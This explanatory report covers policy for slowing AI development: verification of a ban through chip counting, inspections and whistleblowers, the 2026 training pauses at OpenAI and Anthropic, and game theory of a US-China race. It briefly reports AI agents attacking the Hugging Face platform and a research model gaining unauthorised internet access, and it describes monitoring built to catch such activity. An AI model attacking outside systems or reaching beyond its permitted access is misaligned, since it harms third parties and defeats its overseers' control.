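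MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers by canceling confidentiality agreements that kept them from reporting violations, forbidding retaliation, and offering asylum to them and their families. Scher suggests adding rewards like those of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft leaves rewards out, and MIRI warns in its commentary that some governments might see them as payment for betraying one's country.

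Large projects have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would report it. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. In reality the chances are not independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears. Few people would risk reporting a project in a country that imprisons informants.

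AI is also reducing the number of people a project needs. Once it can do most AI research, a secret project would need chips but very few experts, so interviews and whistleblowers would reveal much less. Inspectors could then use software to check what people ask AI models to do. Scher notes that monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But the check would have to cover nearly every cluster able to run a capable model, so inspectors would again need to find the chips.

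Inspectors could learn more at organisations that admit to doing related work. They might station auditors there permanently, as the nuclear regulator has done at every U.S. nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read the organisation's code and report only whether it had found forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets if both sides trusted the system. Inspectors could also examine the code for permitted training runs. If they found a training method that nobody had published or declared, that would be evidence of secret research, and they could stop the developer from using the method on monitored chips.

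These checks could not show that forbidden research had stopped everywhere, because a few people working on a new approach to AI might need only ordinary computers. But the checks could make large projects risky and keep their results out of monitored data centres, which would slow research down. Scher remains unsure how well countries could verify a research ban, and in his 2025 talk he called it one of the plan's weak points.

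### What nuclear and chemical inspectors count

Nuclear inspectors measure uranium and plutonium by weight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does this work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Chemical weapons inspectors count the weapons, their ingredients and the plants that make them. Countries have declared 97 production plants, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed.

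Inspectors would count AI chips and the operations they perform. For the largest sites, their workload might resemble the IAEA's. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100 chips. Not all of them contain AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which do. MIRI's proposed limit is lower still, at 16 chips.

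Inspectors need continuous records of how chips are used as well as periodic visits, because training a forbidden model doesn't change the chip, which can be answering customers' questions the next morning. Highly enriched uranium stays highly enriched until somebody dilutes it, so inspectors can still measure it months later. Chips do have one advantage for inspectors, which is that advanced ones come from a handful of factories, whereas many countries have uranium in the ground.

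Iraq shows the danger of checking only what a government declares. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material without finding a violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement that lets its inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept the agreement.

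American and British intelligence agencies later made the opposite mistake, wrongly concluding that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, and the two countries invaded in 2003. An AI agreement that allowed members to attack suspected projects, as MIRI's does, would need a way to clear projects that were wrongly suspected as well as detect violations.

Surprise inspections could help with both. Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, up to 20 times a year, unless the United States or China vetoed the inspection. MIRI's earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have let a majority of a fifteen-member council order an inspection. Majority rule is much better for verification, though the United States and China might be less willing to accept it. No country has yet called for a surprise inspection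 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so even a strong right to demand one may go unused.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons an agreement would need to build the forbidden system. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, was designed to keep the country about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond.

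Nobody can calculate the breakout time for superintelligence because nobody knows how to build it or how much computing it would take. Suppose, for illustration, that it took one training run of 10^28 FLOP. A country with 5 million H100s could finish in two months, while one with 50,000 would need nearly 16 years. If better methods cut the computing needed to a tenth, those times would fall to six days and about 19 months. Leaving chips in existence therefore makes breakout much faster, and continued research makes it faster still. A country without chips would first have to build chip factories, which Scher and colleagues think could take a decade or more.

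Verification can reveal a violation earlier, though it can't lengthen breakout time. If a government expelled its inspectors, everyone would know the same day, but with a secret project, much of the breakout time may pass before anyone notices. The draft gives a suspected country five days to explain itself, which is reasonable if breakout takes two months but far too long if it takes six days. Keeping chips in a few monitored places helps because other countries know where the chips are, and a few sites are easier to shut down than a thousand.

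AI chips usually last only a few years, so the coalition could shrink the stock gradually, without dismantling any, by letting factories replace fewer chips than wear out. Breakout time would grow as the stock shrank. This would be stricter than the draft, under which production is expected to replace old chips and allow modest growth.

### Surveillance and authoritarian rule

A government that carried out these proposals in full would question and track AI researchers, and would hold a register of every large AI cluster and records of what each one did. It might pay researchers to inform on their colleagues. Some versions would let officials switch chips off remotely, which would give whoever controlled the switch power over every business that relied on those chips. Authoritarian governments would help run the system, which might last for decades. Baker and colleagues, who want verification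 to succeed, warn that without restraint it could expose secrets, hold back innovation and centralise power.

Monitoring would also tend to spread to smaller sites. A system that checks only sites above 10 megawatts affects perhaps a thousand data centres, most of them owned by large companies. As better methods let smaller clusters do the same work, inspectors would have to check tens of thousands of sites, including those of universities and small firms. In MIRI's plan, only the ban on research, which is hard to verify, would keep monitoring from eventually reaching home computers.

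MIRI replies that an unregulated superintelligence would concentrate power far more. But that compares the agreement only with no agreement, so it doesn't show that people need to accept the most intrusive measures. A looser agreement covering only large sites might prevent the same concentration of power for some years with much less surveillance.

Several safeguards would reduce the danger:

- Inspectors could analyse sensitive data on sealed computers that release only a short result, such as whether a training run was legal.
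- Both sides could examine the design of every monitoring device, to make sure that it didn't spy on anything else.
- Several countries could have to agree before anyone switched off another country's chips.
- Searches could require a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had accepted.

Researchers disagree about how far verification should go. Scher suggests funding research into better lie detectors, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology. Their caution seems right, since a reliable lie detector would be useful to any secret police and would still exist after the agreement ended.

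Most of the safeguards protect governments and companies from each other. They do much less for a citizen whose own government uses the agreement as an excuse to watch dissidents. That citizen would depend on national courts, which offer little protection in an authoritarian state. The draft makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation in itself. A revised draft could extend that rule to other abuses of the monitoring system, though the American and Chinese vetoes would weaken it.

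## Pauses and a slower pace

A company can slow its own work without a treaty or foreign inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, for a few weeks at a time. These slowdowns were small, but they show which parts of AI development a pause slows and which continue as before.

### Four ways to slow down

A fixed pause lasts for a set time, which can run out before the work is finished. The 2023 letter asked for six months, and Amodei complained that nobody could say what the time was for. His own company's pause has a clearer purpose. On 30 November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay applies to pretraining and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining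 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the time is mainly for protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay.

A pause can also start with a finding and last until developers have dealt with it. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing, and paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's own safety rules that calls for stronger safeguards, so the company knew what it had to do before it could continue. But this kind of pause begins only after somebody notices the danger. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The events of August give this argument some support, because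 OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, by the time of the pause. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under pressure to approve.

A required wait for each new model would put a lasting limit on the speed of development. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, so that they have time to test it. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how an auditor could check that a company was following a similar rule. The company would send the auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights,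 and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one version, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

A moratorium can target an input that AI development needs. Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from March, would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safety and labour laws. This would give Congress time to legislate and give companies that wanted new data centres a reason to support those laws. Congress has not passed the bill. The bill would also only partly slow AI progress, because research on better methods could continue. Suppose the computing used in the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year while methods improved sixfold, for a combined 24-fold gain. If the bill froze computing at once, methods would still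 improve sixfold a year, and the 24-fold gain would take about 21 months instead of 12.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In January, Amodei still considered stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, he argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress and that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies held back.

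Six months later, his own employees and those of his rivals petitioned the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. Their petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, shortly after the Hugging Face attack. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

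OpenAI was the first of the companies to stop some of its work. On 18 August it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the attack and the evidence about Astra had shown growing risks. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business news site Yicai, that some of this training had resumed by then but the largest planned run was still on hold. Meanwhile, OpenAI used smaller runs to study how the models behaved. It also built monitoring that aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

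A month later OpenAI had to stop again. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by the company in November, says that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. The second pause suggests that the work done during the first had not been enough, but it also shows that OpenAI was willing to stop more than once.

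Between those two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that governments then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts this call with the January essay and attributes the change to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the Hugging Face attack.

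Amodei's position has changed, but less than it may seem. He still rejects a pause of the whole field, and his plan would let training continue. He also estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Democratic countries could slow down for part of that time without anyone else's agreement, but his argument from January still applies to a longer slowdown.

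### How six weeks becomes a few days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

Anthropic recovers most of the six weeks because it is postponing one training run while its researchers keep looking for better methods, using the AI models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, it can use everything they have learned since November, so the new model should be better than the one they would have trained in November.

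Anthropic does lose the new model's help with research for six weeks. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, for example, six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days (6% of 42 days). The loss would be larger if the new model sped up research more, and smaller if the company used the idle chips for experiments.

A waiting period works differently because it repeatedly slows the research itself. If AI assistants that are two months out of date make research 10% slower, a company loses more than a month of progress over a year. The gap between the newest model and the one in use also widens as progress speeds up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table combines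 their results with Lifland's, on the assumption that the waits apply throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

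Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and none of these measures comes close to that. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. The two sets of estimates come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also warns that the estimates are very uncertain.

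The estimate of two to three days leaves out some of the delay's purposes. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit doesn't depend on when dangerous capabilities arrive. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the delay, since it slows capabilities research while speeding up alignment and safety research.

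### Carlsmith's case for restraint

In March 2026 Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, published a long analysis of what he calls capability restraint. His main reason for it is that safety research takes time, and developers fail if they don't have enough time before each new stage of AI, even when AI does most of the research. Someone who accepts that slowing down might be the only way for humanity to survive, but rules it out, is in effect planning for humanity to die in that case.

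He weighs the cost of delay much as the earlier calculations of deaths per year do, but gives great weight to future generations. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably hold back for at least a few years. But he disagrees with those who would demand restraint even for a risk of 1% or less, or lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety. Like Binder, he thinks the decision should depend on how quickly safety is still improving.

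A developer acting alone can "burn a lead", slowing down for as long as it stays ahead, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of burning a lead. Carlsmith thinks neither option is likely to be enough by itself, because a lead may be short and a company that drops out leaves the dangerous work to others. He is more hopeful about national regulation, which can hold back every company in a country.

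He also thinks people focus too much on the order to stop. A good system would let safety research continue, allow harmless uses of AI, and decide when developers may move on to the next stage. He expects that decision to recur at each stage, unlike a single pause after which the race resumes. Within a country, a regulator can study a company's confidential methods and approve them without building AI itself, as aviation regulators approve aircraft. Rival countries would find this much harder, because each would expect foreign officials to pass its secrets to their own government's projects.

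Carlsmith acknowledges that restraint could do harm. He worries most that enforcing it worldwide could put AI in the hands of one project or one dominant country. Restraint could also help authoritarian states catch up, or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. The danger of concentrated power grows with the reach of the restraint. A two-week pause at OpenAI would give nobody new powers, but other developers could keep working.

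### Whether a pause leads to a jump

A pause could also end in the sudden jump that critics fear at the end of a long treaty or a perplexity limit. They call the unused chips and ideas behind such a jump an "overhang". If governments forbade large training runs for six months but restricted nothing else, then at the growth rates used above for data centres, chips would improve the possible training run by a factor of two and methods by a factor of about two and a half. The first run after the pause would therefore be equivalent to one with about five times the computing. Without the pause, developers would have made the same progress in smaller steps, and people could have studied the models in between.

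The estimate for Anthropic's delay is evidence for an overhang. If a six-week delay sets the company back two to three days, it makes up more than 90% of the lost time. That is a reason to expect little benefit from such a short delay, but hardly a reason to expect harm, because the new model would be at most six weeks' progress ahead of the one originally planned.

Longer pauses need a better way to handle the overhang of ideas that accumulate while training is stopped. One option is to restrict research as well as training, so that fewer ideas accumulate. This is why annawang would let companies keep training new models but delay using them internally. Researchers with older assistants find new methods more slowly, so there is less to release when the delay ends. Developers could also use up an overhang gradually by training a series of slightly larger models and testing each one. That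 takes discipline just when rivals are free to race again, so it would probably need a rule that outlasts the pause.

A pause could still help even if the jump is large, because safety research can accumulate during the pause too. Reaching the same capability six months later, with better security and better tests, could be safer than reaching it gradually without them. This depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine", while MIRI expects researchers to learn far less from them.

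### Whether the careful lose their lead

A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to a less careful one. Amodei calls his six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI felt that pressure in August. 刘 reports that investors were disappointed by its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones.

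Better methods eventually let a capped training run match today's larger ones, and they can also let a developer that starts far behind catch up with a paused leader. Carlsmith calculates that a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years at the older rate of progress, roughly threefold a year, or in about 15 months at sixfold a year. It would take longer if the pause also slowed research everywhere.

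These figures favour a short pause over a long one, but they don't show that racing is always the best choice. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the other does, it is 60%, and if both go slowly, it is 10%. Racing therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the other country races, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the other country goes slowly. Each country has good reason to do what it expects the other to do, so if each expects the other to go slowly, both can do so without being forced.

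The example fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, publicly opposed the staff petition on the day it became news and called warnings of AI doom and centralised control the greater danger, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta's chief scientist had signed the petition. A company led by someone with Zuckerberg's view may race whatever its rivals do, and only a law would hold it back.

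A careful company could also find more computing power for safety without slowing its research, by taking it from customers. The economist Li Gan models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In his main case, devoting customers' computing power to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point. The result depends on assumptions about how fast safety research works, which nobody has measured well. A company that turned customers away would also lose revenue, which is part of its lead. Still, Gan's model gives a useful reason to question whether more safety work always requires slower progress.

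The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. It therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, using the pause to seek an international agreement, and resuming slowly only if the talks fail.

### Whether pauses serve the companies

Announcing a pause can be good for business. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his second essay, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters. The week before, they had dipped below their IPO price. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the staff petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that some academics and people in the industry saw the petition as an attempt by leading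 companies to change the rules through regulation once they had begun to fall behind.

OpenAI's pause in August met similar suspicion. 刘 quotes online critics who thought it might be marketing, or a model for companies to explain away training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a pause from a genuine safety pause. Their only evidence that the safeguards were ready when training resumed was OpenAI's own account.

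A rise in the share price on one morning proves little about motives, and a company can profit from a measure that also makes people safer. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", relies on such measures. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks the strategy has a serious drawback, because it works best for the company in the lead. That gives Anthropic a reason to race towards superintelligence too, which pushes its rivals to go faster.

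The suspicion is a good reason to judge a pause by its terms. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants by law. A company protecting its profits would choose the shorter wait, but so would a sincere one that feared falling behind rivals that kept going. Evaluators inside the company could check whether the new model stayed out of capabilities research for those 14 days. Otherwise, the public would have to take the company's word for it. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

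### How to tell whether a slowdown worked

A slowdown works only if capabilities grow more slowly than they would have without it, and small effects are almost impossible to detect. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026. If a six-week delay set back all progress at that rate, log-perplexity would end up about 0.018 higher than without the delay. If the actual delay were two to three days, the difference would be about 0.001, which is too small to detect because new models arrive so irregularly.

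A slowdown on the scale Amodei hopes for would be large enough that it should show up over several generations of models, both in how well they predict text and in finished models' test scores. If AI would reach critical levels of capability in two years at the current pace, gaining one extra year would mean cutting the average rate of growth by a third, and gaining two extra years would mean halving it.

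For a pause to work, growth in AI capabilities would have to slow at rival companies too, or the most capable AI in the world would be advancing as fast as before. The slowdown would also have to last. If capabilities jumped back to the old trend as soon as the pause ended, the pause would have delayed them only while it was in force. Auditors could check whether the pause caused the slowdown by looking at how much computing power each company had used for capabilities research, because growth can also slow when researchers run out of ideas or money.

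The figures published so far show no slowdown. Larsen and colleagues describe a "remarkable acceleration" in OpenAI's text-prediction scores over the past year or so, a period that includes the company's first pauses. Those pauses were too short to stand out in the data, and Anthropic won't begin pretraining its delayed model until January.

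## Whether states would agree and keep to it

A country that stops alone gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimated that the United States would gain perhaps six months. A longer halt needs at least two governments that would rather stop together than race, and each must believe the other will stop.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states can each race to superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If one races alone and succeeds, it gains 10 and the other loses 5. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 5, which is worth about 2 after subtracting some expense. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose 100, whoever caused it. These numbers are invented, but the order of the outcomes is plausible.

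Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. If the other side stops, racing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 10/110, about 9%. If *p* is higher, a state that expects its rival to stop does better by stopping too.

If the other side races, racing is worth 2 − 102*p* and stopping is worth −5 − 95*p*. Racing is better by 7(1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. A state that stopped would still suffer any catastrophe the race caused, and if there were none, it would have lost the race.

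| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone | Both racing | Stopping alone | Confidence in the rival needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −3.1 | −9.8 | Racing is always better |
| 10% | −1 | −8.2 | −14.5 | 86% |
| 20% | −12 | −18.4 | −24 | 32% |
| 50% | −45 | −49 | −52.5 | 7% |

When the risk is below about 2%, both states would rather race than halt together. Between 2% and 9%, both would be better off halting, but each would gain by cheating, so an agreement would need penalties heavy enough to make cheating unprofitable. Above 9%, neither wants to cheat if the other is keeping to the halt.

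### Why assurance matters more than persuasion

In Carlsmith's two-country example, with a 20% risk, governments that both dread a race may race anyway because each expects the other to. More warnings about superintelligence might not change this, because each government needs evidence that the other will stop. At that risk, a government should stop if it thinks there is at least a 32% chance that its rival will too.

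Persuasion can still move governments above the 9% threshold, and the more dangerous they think a race would be, the less confidence they need in each other. But even a convinced government can't safely act on its belief until it knows what its rival is doing.

In a debate in the British Parliament, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit (Hansard, 2026). Such an offer is easy to make, and nobody can hold him to it until there is a way to tell whether the others have stopped.

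Besides raising confidence, inspections can reduce the harm to a state whose rival cheats. In the game, a state that stops alone finds out too late that its rival has cheated to respond. If inspectors caught the cheating early, the state could resume its own work and might lose much less than 5. A government could then accept a halt with less trust in its rival.

### What the game leaves out

The result can depend heavily on the payoffs. Suppose a government thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, so that the harm from losing the race is 100 instead of 5. At a 20% risk, the confidence it needs before stopping rises from 32% to about 78%. Reassuring such a government about how its rival would use AI could matter as much as warning it about misalignment.

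The game also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, but competition might make both careless. If a second racer raised the risk of catastrophe from 20% to more than about 25.5%, a state would do better to stop even while its rival kept going. So a government would have a selfish reason to pause alone if it believed that its own racing made a catastrophe much more likely.

Real governments also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 3% and the other at 30%, the first will want to cheat on an agreement that the second would want to keep. A president may also inherit a promise from a predecessor who took the danger more seriously. The game has only two states, but a real halt would eventually have to bind other developers. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else.

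### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month, and the two governments then announced a regular AI dialogue, with another round planned for November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026).

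ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and the Chinese version of the announcement refers simply to AI, so the name doesn't show that the two states are negotiating about superintelligence.

The incident channel could be more useful than it sounds. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese networks the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident. A channel that worked well then might also build some of the trust that a later agreement would need, though it doesn't limit what either country may develop.

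Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. China's Foreign Ministry didn't describe any specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

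The most concrete result was an agreement on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so a company could build a superintelligence without violating it.

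Bessent said in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead over China. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the American government says

Trump has given two reasons for rejecting limits. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Someone who believes that puts the risk below the threshold in the game and would need evidence of the danger to support limits. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Someone with that view might accept limits if China demonstrably accepted them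 too.

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump returned to opposing global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. That is a good objection to a moratorium by the United States alone, but it doesn't apply to one that China also has to keep.

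The administration's main domestic step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

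The accord doesn't cap capabilities or require anyone to slow down, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no legal penalty. It could still help with a later agreement, because auditors already working inside American companies could check whether those companies kept to a limit. China would have little reason to believe auditors the companies had hired, so inspectors both governments trusted would have to confirm the auditors' findings.

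According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), the companies' own proposals for a slower pace would first require the industry to agree on what counts as slower and who checks it. The government would then have to let competitors coordinate, which antitrust law may forbid, and turn their agreement into law so that no company could ignore it. Leicht doubted that Congress would act in time.

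### What China says

After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked all countries to promote open and inclusive AI development. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also reports the reactions of Chinese analysts. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, didn't believe any company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings about runaway AI a cover for companies protecting their investments.

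These analysts study trade and industry, and a state newspaper chose their quotes, so they don't represent all Chinese opinion. Several prominent Chinese academics signed the call for red lines in 2025. But the suspicion has some basis. In the essay where Amodei asked companies to slow down, he also asked Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models. From Beijing, that can look like a plan to preserve America's lead.

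Another weakness of the game is that it gives both states 0 if they stop. A halt that froze the current ranking would be worth less to the country in second place. China might therefore want something in return, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of permitted AI, but the latest American restrictions do the opposite.

China says it wants international rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute of China's Commerce Ministry, told Global Times that major economies in particular needed to coordinate. These statements are compatible with an agreement on testing or incidents, but neither man proposed stopping development.

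Singer thinks Beijing probably rejects a slowdown because of its rivalry with Washington, and that its position could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is plausible, since Beijing would find a warning from Chinese engineers harder to dismiss as a foreign trick. However, the best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, so the evidence may arrive late.

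### The United Nations and the British government

World leaders discussed AI at length when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, recounts the week. On Monday the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led the 22-country declaration on human control. On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries needed common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

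A declaration by 22 countries could help make a limit respectable, but it can't reassure the United States and China about each other. Governments without a leading AI company also give up little by supporting restraint.

Britain is a more informative case, because it has a major AI laboratory and a respected government institute for testing models. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, announced none. She said that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She said the government was prepared to take further action, but declined to speculate about legislation. She also argued that Britain's resilience depended on being competitive in AI.

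Most of the peers who opposed or doubted a moratorium thought it wouldn't work, and several accepted that the danger was real. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term with Trump in office. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence while the West held back. He was objecting to a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. A terrorist group also couldn't secretly assemble the thousands of chips that a leading model needs today, though better methods may eventually make that fear more realistic.

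### What earlier treaties achieved

Supporters of a moratorium pointed out in the House of Lords that rival states had reached agreements in worse times. Those agreements have a mixed record, and not all the reasons some succeeded apply to superintelligence.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has done better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it. Like nuclear weapons, advanced AI requires scarce equipment that a few suppliers control, and it frightens even the countries that lead in developing it. But the treaty let five countries keep their weapons while almost all others went without. A ban on superintelligence would also apply to the leading countries, which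 have the most to gain from building it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned the great powers from developing biological weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the countries responsible for the treaty, secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too. Game theory predicts this kind of failure when states have only each other's promises to rely on. Cheating was easy because the same laboratory could do permitted and forbidden work, which is also true of AI research.

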